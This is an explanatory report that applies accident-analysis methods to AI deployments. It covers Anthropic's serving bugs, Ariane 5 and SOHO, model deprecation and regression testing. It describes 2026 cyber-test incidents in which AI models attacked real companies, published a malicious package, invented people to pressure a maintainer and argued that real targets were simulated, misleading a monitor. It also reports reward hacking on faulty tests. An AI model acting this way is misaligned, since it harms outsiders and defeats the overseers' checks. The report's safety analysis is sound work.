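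On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning from a session once, after the user had been away for more than an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept editing files with less and less record of why it had started, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test did not catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated changes, one of them an internal-only experiment, made it hard for Anthropic's staff to reproduce.

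On 16 April Anthropic added a prompt instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no harm. Anthropic later ran a wider set of tests, removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

For about seven weeks, then, a firm using Claude Opus 4.6 through Claude Code could have had quite a different experience of it from a firm using it through the API. Anthropic has said more of its staff will use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public, and it will test every prompt change on each AI model separately.

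### Ariane 5 and SOHO

Space engineers had met the same problem in the 1990s, with the Ariane 5 rocket and the SOHO solar observatory.

Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to navigation software carried over from Ariane 4. One function in that software allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped late, and it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. Ariane 5 did not need this function, but the engineers left it in so that both rockets would have the same software.

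The function converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format with a fixed upper limit. Seven conversions of this kind could fail if the number was too large. The engineers protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%, reasoning that these three numbers could never get that large. This was true of the speed value on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and the number went over the limit. The backup unit had the same software and had shut down for the same reason a twentieth of a second before the main one.

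Several organisations had agreed to leave those values unprotected. They had also agreed to omit the Ariane 5 trajectory from the navigation unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. The board found that the volume of documents had effectively hidden the assumption from outside reviewers, though nobody intended this. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced the navigation units with software imitations that did not contain the fault. The board thought suppliers of critical equipment should have to declare its operating limits.

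The equivalent for an AI product is an integrator that keeps the same version of an AI model and gives it a new job. The SOHO spacecraft, which the European Space Agency (ESA) and NASA ran together, is closer to the Claude cases. If something went wrong, SOHO would enter a safe mode that kept it pointed at the Sun. The safe mode relied on one gyroscope, Gyro A, to detect rolling. The operations team sometimes stopped Gyro A to reduce wear. When it did, it also had to switch on a function that would restart the gyroscope if SOHO entered safe mode.

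In February 1997 the team changed a procedure called A_CONFIG_N to add an option for stopping Gyro A, but left out the command for the restart function. According to the NASA/ESA investigation (1998), the person who made the change did not know the spacecraft well enough. Nobody outside the operations team, including ESA and the manufacturer, heard about the change. The procedure kept its old name, so anyone who checked the day's plan, which was a list of procedure names, would have seen nothing unusual.

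The team first used the new option 16 months later, on 24 June 1998. That evening a second procedure left another gyroscope, Gyro B, on a setting that exaggerated the roll rate twentyfold, and the spacecraft went into safe mode. The team corrected Gyro B but did not notice that Gyro A had stopped, so Gyro A showed no roll while Gyro B showed that the spacecraft had begun to spin. The team decided that Gyro B was broken and turned it off. They lost contact with the spacecraft about five and a half hours after the first alarm. At any time in between, checking whether Gyro A was spinning would have prevented the accident.

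According to a NASA (2013) case study, SOHO had already entered safe mode four times and recovered because the faulty changes were not yet in use. The team had tested each change on a simulator, but never all of them together. OpenAI also tested the GPT-4o changes separately at first, but it later tested the combined version and still missed the problem.

### What a version name fixes

An integrator can avoid unexpected new weights by requesting a particular version of an AI model, called a snapshot. In 2025 Anthropic advised customers to use dated snapshots, which "do not change", in finished products. Customers could instead use an alias ending in "latest", which switched to the newest snapshot whenever one came out.

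Anthropic's current documentation is more careful. In it, Anthropic explains that the weights behind a version name are fixed, but that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the software that picks each token) can change, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour. It tells customers that if a stable version starts behaving differently, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update. In August 2025, an integrator that had specified the Sonnet 4 snapshot could still have had its requests misrouted. Like A_CONFIG_N, the snapshot name was accurate, but customers could easily assume it covered more than it did.

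Snapshots also expire. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public AI model. In the autumn 2024 version, it promised six months for most of them. Anthropic usually commits to keeping a new model for at least a year, so customers can plan for the earliest retirement date. On 15 June 2026, after two months' notice, it retired Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Replit's agent had used when it deleted Lemkin's database. Amazon's cloud service and one of Google's set their own retirement dates, and Anthropic advises cloud customers not to rely on getting an email from Anthropic.

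OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before shutting down its main AI models, three months for specialised ones, and sometimes only two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal concerns require it to move faster. In October 2026 it gave three months' notice for the remaining GPT-4o snapshots, without explaining why they did not get six. Customers can also misunderstand a notice. In a forum post titled *Clarification needed*, a firm using a dated snapshot of GPT-5 mini asked whether OpenAI was shutting down only that snapshot or the whole family. OpenAI's list includes both.

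Requests to a retired Claude model fail, and Google says the same of retired models on its cloud service. The integrator then at least learns that something has changed. Some services instead replace the AI model automatically. *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a tracking site, reports that Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of some GPT-4o deployments from 9 March 2026, about three weeks before their retirement. On 1 December 2026 Google announced automatic routing for its Argon and Gemini 2.5 models, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, so products built on them may continue to work.

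Automatically replacing the AI model is convenient for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, but an outage may be safer than an untested substitute for an agent that can delete records.

### Regression testing

OpenAI and Anthropic both advise customers to test a replacement model before switching to it. The usual method is regression testing, which means running the same saved tasks on the old and new versions and checking whether any results got worse. Suppose a car rental firm tests its booking agent on four tasks.

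| Saved task | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the booking that the customer names | Pass | Pass |
| Read "3/4" as 3 April for a British customer | Fail | Pass |
| Ask before deleting a customer's record | Pass | Fail |
| Quote the correct late-return fee | Pass | Pass |

Both versions score three out of four, but the firm should not switch, because the old version misread a date while the new one made a deletion that nobody approved. Total scores hide this difference, so the firm has to compare results task by task and decide beforehand which failures rule out a new version.

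Four tasks are far too few in practice. An AI model may also pass a task once and fail it the next time, so the firm has to run each task repeatedly. Integrators could once make answers less random by lowering a setting called temperature, but they can't change it on Anthropic's newer AI models.

Rare faults are difficult to catch even with a much larger set. Suppose the firm runs 200 separate tasks and normally sees about 10 failures. Suppose also that the routing bug of August 2025 is affecting 0.8% of requests, and that one misrouted request in ten gives an answer bad enough to fail. The chance that the bug causes even one failure in the whole run is

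$$1-(1-0.008\times 0.1)^{200}\approx 0.15.$$

In the worst hour, with 16% of requests misrouted, the bug would add about three failures to the usual 10, an increase the firm could easily attribute to chance. On these assumptions, Anthropic's difficulty in detecting the bug is less surprising, and an integrator with fewer tests would have been very unlikely to detect it alone.

A more specific test can work better than a general evaluation. For example, a program can check every answer the product gives for Thai characters in English text, without having to assess the answer's quality. Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters after the 2025 faults. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of such narrow tests on the serving code and thought Anthropic relied too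 heavily on general evaluations.

A firm that tests only when it changes versions will also miss any problem that arises between those dates, including all three of the 2025 bugs. Anthropic now runs quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its customers. An integrator can run its own saved tasks every day through the same connection that its product uses, but it will have to pay for those requests and maintain the tests itself. OpenAI has scheduled its own testing dashboard to close on 30 November 2026 and directs customers to a separate tool, Promptfoo.

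## The 2026 safety tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several AI models that were meant to attack practice targets in cybersecurity tests attacked real people and companies that had no part in the tests. The tests differed from commercial deployments because the testers had asked the models to break into something and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. But the work passed between organisations much as it does with a commercial product. The testers also kept detailed records of what the models did and wrote, so these are the best-documented handoff accidents involving frontier AI models.

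### Anthropic's four incidents

In a capture-the-flag exercise, an AI model gets a fictional story and a target machine, and has to retrieve a secret called the flag. Anthropic runs many such exercises before it releases a model. In these tests, Anthropic was both the developer and the operator. An outside company, Irregular, had built the practice environment, a role similar to an integrator's. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open.

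On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its AI models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began checking its own records two days later. It found three incidents among 141,006 test runs and described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 September, covers all four.

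The earliest case happened in January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it got into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information.

Claude Opus 4.7's fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. In four runs, the model had trouble with the fictional target, came across the real company online and attacked it instead. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' data and deleted a user's account.

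In the third case, the target machine for an internal research model shut down automatically after 24 hours. While searching for it, the model broke into the systems of unrelated organisations. The model stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security firms that examine new packages, but Mythos 5 still got into one firm's live database.

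### What each party took to be true

The safety constraint in these tests was that an AI model must not act on anything outside the exercise. The table gives each controller's process model for a CAST analysis, as far as Anthropic's reports describe it.

| Controller | What it took to be true | What could have corrected it | How long the error lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The environment had no internet access | Testing the connections beforehand, watching runs live, reading more transcripts | From at least January to 23 July; it found the January incident only in August |
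| Irregular | Apparently the same | The same checks, and its own network logs | Until the July review |
| Early Opus 4.6 | The machines it found belonged to the exercise | A list of permitted targets, or a working command to end the task | The whole run, apart from brief doubts |
| Opus 4.7 | It had permission to attack the real company | A list of permitted targets | The whole run, though it soon noticed that the company was real |
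| Internal research model | It was inside a sealed copy of the internet | Its own checks, most of which pointed to the real internet | About 600 actions |
| Mythos 5 | By its own account, it was in a simulation | The responses it got from real systems | The whole run |

Anthropic attributes the open connection both to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and to a "misconfiguration" that neither company knew about. These would be different mismatches. A misunderstanding suggests that the companies had different ideas about the environment or about who was supposed to isolate it. If neither knew of the connection, they shared a mistaken belief, as Boeing and the FAA did about pilots, and neither could correct the other. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what each company had agreed to check, which Anthropic's July report does not include. Irregular was conducting its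 own investigation.

Either way, the mismatch counts as a cause, because Anthropic would probably not have run the cybersecurity tests if it had known about the internet access earlier. It stopped all of them on the day it found signs of that access.

The tests produced plenty of feedback, but nobody was reading it as they ran. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, enough time for someone watching to intervene. Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that it had found a real website with real users. But Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, automatically and after the fact, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Earlier in the year, the company had made a large effort to improve its security and had extended monitoring of its own coding agents, but that work did not cover tests in other companies' environments. By the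 time Anthropic published its July report, it had reached two of the three affected organisations described there, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic's first search of its records had a similar weakness. It covered the runs in which the company thought Claude could have had internet access, but missed others in which Claude also had access. Staff came across those runs while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that had agreed to investigate. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious.

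The prompt was a poor control. "You do not have internet access" was a false description of the environment. It gave the AI model a wrong process model and did not forbid anything. Anthropic now recommends the form "You should not access the internet", which would have applied whether or not there was a connection. None of the four prompts named the systems that were part of the exercise.

The broken command in the January test left the AI model with no way to report that the exercise had gone wrong. Anthropic later tested the internal research model with a working command of this kind and a promise that it would not be penalised for using it. When the trial began at the point where the model found its target gone, it gave up the task every time, within four turns.

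### Did a false belief cause the attacks?

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this account, Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew the account in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. Accident investigators face the same problem with people, whose sincere explanations may be wrong.

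The September study's replays provided better evidence. If a false belief caused an action, correcting the belief should change the action, so researchers went back to a point in the record, changed something the AI model had just seen, and let it continue. When a replay ran for several turns, another AI model simulated the responses.

Opus 4.7 was wrong about having permission, and it mostly stopped when given better information. In the unaltered replays, it interacted with the real company's systems in some way about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was a genuine, long-established business barely changed this (67%), as expected, because Opus 4.7 already knew that. A notice in the system's output that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading pages or data. A firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus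 4.7 was also careless, because it questioned its permission in only 1.5% of the replays.

The results for the internal research model are mixed. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the model had decided to stop. But when researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky. When they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, it stopped every time. When they replayed its earlier deliberations with only clear evidence that the internet was real, it left the real targets alone but always looked for simulated ones to attack instead.

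Mythos 5's behaviour is much harder to explain by a false belief. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. It could recognise evidence of a real system, but rarely did so while working on the task. When researchers later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each response from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions were followed by a clear conclusion that the system was real.

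In the replays, stronger evidence that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. When that evidence appeared just before Mythos 5 settled on its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the evidence. An explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of those replays it then looked for a simulated place to upload it.

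Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the record ended with a reminder to deal only with the systems named in the task, but in only 40% when three turns of its own work followed the reminder. Anthropic calls this effect momentum, and found the same pattern in Opus 4.7 and the internal research model. A thermostat has no such momentum, because it acts on the latest reading however long it has been heating the room.

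Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activity and found weak signs that the model had doubts it did not write down. The tools for this can produce false explanations, and Anthropic does not treat the result as decisive.

The written reasoning could also have misled other controllers. Anthropic tested a new kind of monitor that reads an AI model's reasoning after a run. It caught the other incidents but would have missed Mythos 5's, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. An operator relying on that monitor would have accepted the same false claim, whether it was the AI model's mistake or its excuse.

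### A test with the internet connected on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also had an incident in the same month, while testing Mythos 5 and six other models. Unlike Anthropic, AISI knew the models could reach the internet. It had given them access so that they could download tools and so that the test would match what a capable human attacker could do.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran the exercise 122 times. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by AI models against real people or organisations, spread across 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, though it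 says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, about one in five, included unsanctioned actions. This should not be read as a general rate, because some of the runs affected each other and most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them.

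AISI noticed much sooner than Anthropic had. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. This was general monitoring that happened to pick up one agent's traffic, as nobody had set up a monitor for the test itself.

AISI understood the connection but misjudged what the AI models would do with it. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier AI models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as they improved, which is an example of asynchronous evolution. It also did not specifically tell the AI models not to use the internet in this way or deceive people, because it had not been clear that AI models with alignment training needed such an instruction. (UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*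 (2026) defines alignment as whether an AI model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given.) Anthropic was no better informed, since its checks before release had not shown misalignment this severe.

In a number of runs, an error in AISI's task prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the rules. This probably encouraged the agent to look for a solution outside them, but it does not explain all the rule-breaking, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

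Meta disclosed a case in August that also involved an outside tester. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, reportedly exploited a weakness in a real third-party service during a cybersecurity test, according to an entry linked from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633*.

### The replay experiment

During the AISI test, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". It also wrote that GitHub, the site that hosts the open-source project, was probably "genuinely real", according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It might therefore have attacked the maintainer because it sincerely believed this one person was a character in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

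An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text, so on long tasks the software periodically replaces the record of the model's work with a summary. The summary in the incident described real people as simulated, which passed the error on to the next part of the task. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and reworded it neutrally. They then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. They ran Mythos 5 from this summary 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Another AI model simulated every response, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

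With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits. But its behaviour did not change. With all 16, it still continued the attack, either preparing it or carrying it out, in all 25 runs. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, Mythos 5 went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

Judging by its answers, the clarifications corrected Mythos 5's belief that the maintainer was simulated. The attacks continued, so that belief probably explains at most some of them. An explicit prohibition worked far better, but not every time. Misidentification likewise explained only part of what the F-15 pilots did over Iraq.

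One objection is that Mythos 5 may not have accepted the clarifications, whatever it said when asked. That is possible, but if its answers do not count as evidence, the only remaining evidence that it held the false belief is the attack that the belief is meant to explain. A second objection is that the replay really was a simulation, so an AI model that worked this out would have been right to think nobody could get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results for this reason. In a related set of simulated tests, however, Mythos 5 wrote in fewer than 10% of runs that its results were fabricated, and the researchers do not think such suspicions undermine their main findings about it.

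A plain statement stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route in Anthropic's replay but not in AISI's. Anthropic put the statement in the latest response, before the model had committed to a plan, while AISI put its clarifications in a summary when the attack was already under way. Given what Anthropic found about momentum, this could account for much of the difference in results, and it would mean that having the right information somewhere in the record is not enough.

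The reasons Mythos 5 gave suggest more than an honest mistake. Asked whether the maintainer was real, it often cited a file in the project written for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer must be a bot, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the task to continue. Random errors would have supported both conclusions. In many other runs, the AI models did not raise the question. When a model continued the attack, it mentioned harm to real people or systems in its reasoning in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model.

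Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven AI models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, if asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never did. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in three of the seven models.

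### Mistakes about the environment and about the AI model

These incidents involve two kinds of process-model mismatch. An environment mismatch is a wrong picture of the AI model's surroundings, including what it can connect to, who owns the systems it can reach and what it is allowed to do. A disposition mismatch is a wrong picture of what the AI model tends to do in a given situation. The earlier accidents with coding agents involved both.

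| Case | Environment mismatch | Disposition mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Lemkin did not know that the app had only one database | He expected the agent to obey the code freeze |
| PocketOS | The team did not know that its token could delete live data | It relied on the agent to follow written safety rules |
| Anthropic's tests | The company thought that there was no internet access | It did not expect Mythos 5 to carry on despite signs that its targets were real |
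| AISI's test | In some runs, the agent wrongly believed that no permitted solution existed | AISI expected the AI models to stay within the exercise without specific instructions |

STAMP handles environment mismatches well because an analyst can name who was wrong, what feedback was missing and what would have happened with the right information. An engineer could have checked before the first run whether the machines in Irregular's environment could reach the internet. Anthropic believes that sealing the environment as intended would have prevented all four of its incidents, including Mythos 5's.

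Wrong beliefs about a system's dispositions also fit Leveson's definition of a process-model mismatch, because a process model includes how the controlled process responds. Boeing's wrong assumptions about pilots were a mismatch of this kind, and the NTSB could recommend a way to improve them. But an analyst using STAMP can conclude only that AISI needed to understand Mythos 5 better. STAMP has no method for gaining that understanding, and the available methods give conflicting results.

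Anthropic simulated the incidents, including AISI's, and found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. AISI wrote 100 simulated scenarios and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 made such an attempt in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Mythos 5 was clearly the worst in both studies, but an operator deciding whether to trust Opus 5 would reach very different conclusions from 30% and 1%. The studies used different scenarios and definitions of harm, which may explain the gap, but the operator still wouldn't know which figure is closer to its own case. The newer models also recognised more often that they were probably being tested, so their lower rates may overstate the improvement.

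Asking an AI model what it would do is no substitute for measuring what it does. After the incident, Anthropic's researchers cut the internal research model's record at chosen points and asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It answered no in 225 of 300 cases, but in 210 of those it continued with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do. The source of the tendency is still unknown. AISI suspects training that rewards finishing tasks, but had no access to the details of that training. Anthropic did, and could not identify a single cause.

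With an environment mismatch, sealing the environment protects people even if nobody understands the AI model. This is harder when the AI model needs the access to do its job, as it did in AISI's test and as many commercial agents do. A car rental firm's booking agent, for example, must be able to change live bookings. The firm can limit the damage by narrowing the agent's permissions, but it still depends on what the AI model is disposed to do with the permissions that remain.

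## A system with no design specification

AISI and Anthropic had to replay Mythos 5's work hundreds of times to find out what it tended to do, because nobody had written that down in advance. By contrast, Boeing's engineers decided when MCAS would move the stabiliser, and by how much, before any aircraft carried it. They were wrong about how pilots would respond, but they started with a description of the software. An AI developer chooses the training methods and examples, then forms its process model by testing the trained system.

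Developers write requirements for how an AI model should behave, comparable to a rule that an aircraft must warn its crew of a stall. A design specification also describes how the machine will meet those requirements, including which inputs lead to which outputs. An AI model's code contains little of this. It contains instructions for multiplying long lists of numbers, and the numbers come from training.

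Kroll and colleagues include among their open research questions whether STAMP's tools need to change because AI systems are "often specified inductively rather than procedurally". A procedural specification gives the steps, for example "if the customer cancels less than 24 hours before collection, charge one day's hire". An inductive specification might be 10,000 past cancellations with the fee that staff charged for each. Training finds a rule that fits these examples, but many rules may fit, and the developer does not choose among them directly.

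Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to machine learning, mostly in vehicles and robots. Only two analysed how the system was developed as well as how it ran. Qi and colleagues consider this a serious gap because the cause of a machine learning failure may lie in the data or the training, whereas the record of an ordinary system's failure in operation is normally enough to find its cause. Their version of STPA therefore adds control loops for data preparation, training and evaluation, and divides the trained network into its layers.

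Developers could use the first of these additions, but integrators mostly could not, because they do not have the training data. Dividing the network into layers helps only if the analyst knows what each layer does, which is much harder for a frontier AI model than for the small vision and driving systems in the survey. Rismani and colleagues point out that a linear model, such as the one behind their infection warnings for premature babies, is far easier to interpret than an image generator. An engineer can see how much weight the linear model gives each measurement.

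### Comparing a machine with a belief about it

With a design specification, analysts can search for process-model mismatches before an accident. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, represents the machine as one automaton and the operator's beliefs about it as another. Each automaton lists the possible states and the events that cause a move from one state to another. A program runs both automata through the same events in every possible order and reports any sequence after which their states don't match.

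Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. Air traffic control told one crew to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed altitude capture, a function that should end the climb at that height. Shortly after 4,000 feet the autopilot began to level off, which automatically disarmed capture. A tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This took the autopilot out of its levelling-off mode, and with capture disarmed, nothing remained to stop the climb. The captain said "Oops, it didn't arm" as the aircraft went through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet a minute.

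A pilot could reasonably believe that capture, once armed, stays on until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude or the pilot turns it off. The table compares what the autopilot does at each event with what this pilot would expect.

| Event | Capture armed? | Levelling off? | Will the aircraft stop at 5,000 feet? | Does the pilot think so? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
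| Aircraft gets near 5,000 feet | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot changes the rate of climb | No | No | No | Yes |

The aircraft will stop if capture is armed or if the autopilot is levelling off, so the program only has to look for a state in which the last two columns differ. It found this one in 0.24 seconds. Leveson and Palmer had already found the same trap by examining a formal description of the autopilot by hand, and had suggested a repair. When Rushby's program checked the repaired version, it found that selecting "altitude hold" now disarmed capture while the pilot still believed it was on. After two further changes, the program checked all seven possible states and found no disagreement.

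Rushby did not know whether his description matched the real autopilot. No one can read a pilot's beliefs directly, so he used a plausible belief that training materials might suggest. But for the system he described, the result covers every order of events, while test pilots in a simulator can try only a small fraction of them. He also cites Degani and Heymann, who described an autopilot that made it impossible for its operator to predict the results of certain actions.

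Some of the other uses that Rushby proposes would suit the companies in an AI deployment. An analyst could turn an instruction manual into an automaton and compare it with the machine, check a process model that fits one type of aircraft against another type, or compare the beliefs of a pilot and an air traffic controller. An integrator could use the same tools to check a developer's usage guide, find out what a new version changes, or see where its own beliefs conflict with the operator's.

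### Why an AI model offers no such automaton

An AI model is a program that calculates definite probabilities from its input, so in principle it has an automaton too. The automaton would be enormous, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens.

The number of possible prompts would matter less if an analyst could group them. An aircraft's altitude can also take a huge number of values, but Rushby reduced them to whether the aircraft was near its target altitude, because that was the condition on which the autopilot changed mode. Nobody chose such conditions for an AI model. An analyst who sorted prompts into those that tell the agent to change nothing and those that do not would be assuming that the model treats every prompt in a group alike, which is what the analyst needs to find out.

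The software around the AI model does have a specification, so the method still works there. Rushby's descriptions deliberately allow some physically impossible sequences of events, because a design that is safe with the extra behaviour is also safe without it. An analyst can take this further and assume that the AI model may send any command at any time. For Replit's product in July 2025, the search would need only two events to find a mismatch: the user declares a code freeze, and the agent deletes the database. The user still believes that the data cannot change, although it has been deleted. A version in which the agent cannot write to the live database would pass the same check.

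A car rental firm's booking agent would fail an analysis that assumes it may do anything within its permissions. The agent has to be able to cancel bookings, so the analysis will conclude that it may cancel every booking the firm has. That is true but of little use to a firm deciding whether to deploy the agent, because the firm needs to know how likely this is.

### What a clean test result can show

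Suppose that an AI model has a probability $p$ of failing on each task, and that the tasks are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tasks is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time, set

$$(1-p)^n=0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A tester who sees no failures in $n$ tasks can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about $3/n$. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

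If a system completes 10,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. A product used a million times a day could fail 300 times a day and still be within that limit. The true number may be zero, but this test could not show that. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take about three million trials without a failure. If one of the original 10,000 trials had failed, the limit would be about 470 failures a day.

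These figures hold only if the test tasks are a random sample of the tasks the AI model will be given in use. Suppose agents come across a stray access token in 1% of real tasks and misuse it one time in ten. A million tasks a day would then cause 1,000 misuses. A random sample of 10,000 tasks would include about ten misuses, so it would be almost impossible to find none. But a tester whose environment contains no stray tokens will never find any, and will calculate an upper limit of 300 misuses a day when the real number is more than three times as high.

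The failure rate can also change when an integrator rewrites the system prompt, adds a tool or moves to a new version. Some of these changes will have no effect, and with a designed system an engineer could often tell from the specification which ones matter. Without a specification, the integrator has to test again after each change, and even then must assume that the AI model behaves in tests as it does in use.

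Leveson meant STAMP to avoid numbers of this kind. According to Kroll and colleagues, she developed the theory partly because accident probabilities are so hard to estimate, and she considers them unknowable. Kroll and colleagues define a safety claim as a claim that the system will avoid losses in every foreseen state, and they call keeping losses below a tolerable rate risk management. Testing alone can support only a claim that losses will stay below such a rate. To support a safety claim, a firm needs a part that it can analyse completely, such as a token that does not permit deletion.

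### Same question, different answers

Several studies from 2026 suggest that small differences in conditions can have large effects. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered them repeatedly.

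The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. They succeeded at least once in every group of questions, so they could do the tasks, though not every time. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

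An integrator that tries a question once and gets the right answer will probably conclude that the AI model can do the task. That conclusion is correct, but it is a poor process model for a product that will answer similar questions all day. If an agent is right 97% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 54% of the time.

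Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one AI model had already got wrong in a preliminary trial, so easy questions in general would produce fewer failures. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the models had no tools. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often an agent will delete something.

### What one sentence can change

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) uses a setting closer to the work of a coding agent. Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told the agents not to bypass tests or write special code for them, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly. An agent that got its code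 past the faulty test had therefore cheated.

Most of the 17 experiments used one AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows how often it cheated in different circumstances. Its weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| The task, plus a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
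| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted and then reversed after an audit | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |

An integrator might add the sentence about acceptance just to explain how its product works. The sentence does not withdraw the rule against cheating. A developer that had tested the AI model without that sentence would have told the integrator to expect cheating in about one case in 14, but the integrator would have seen it in nearly one in two.

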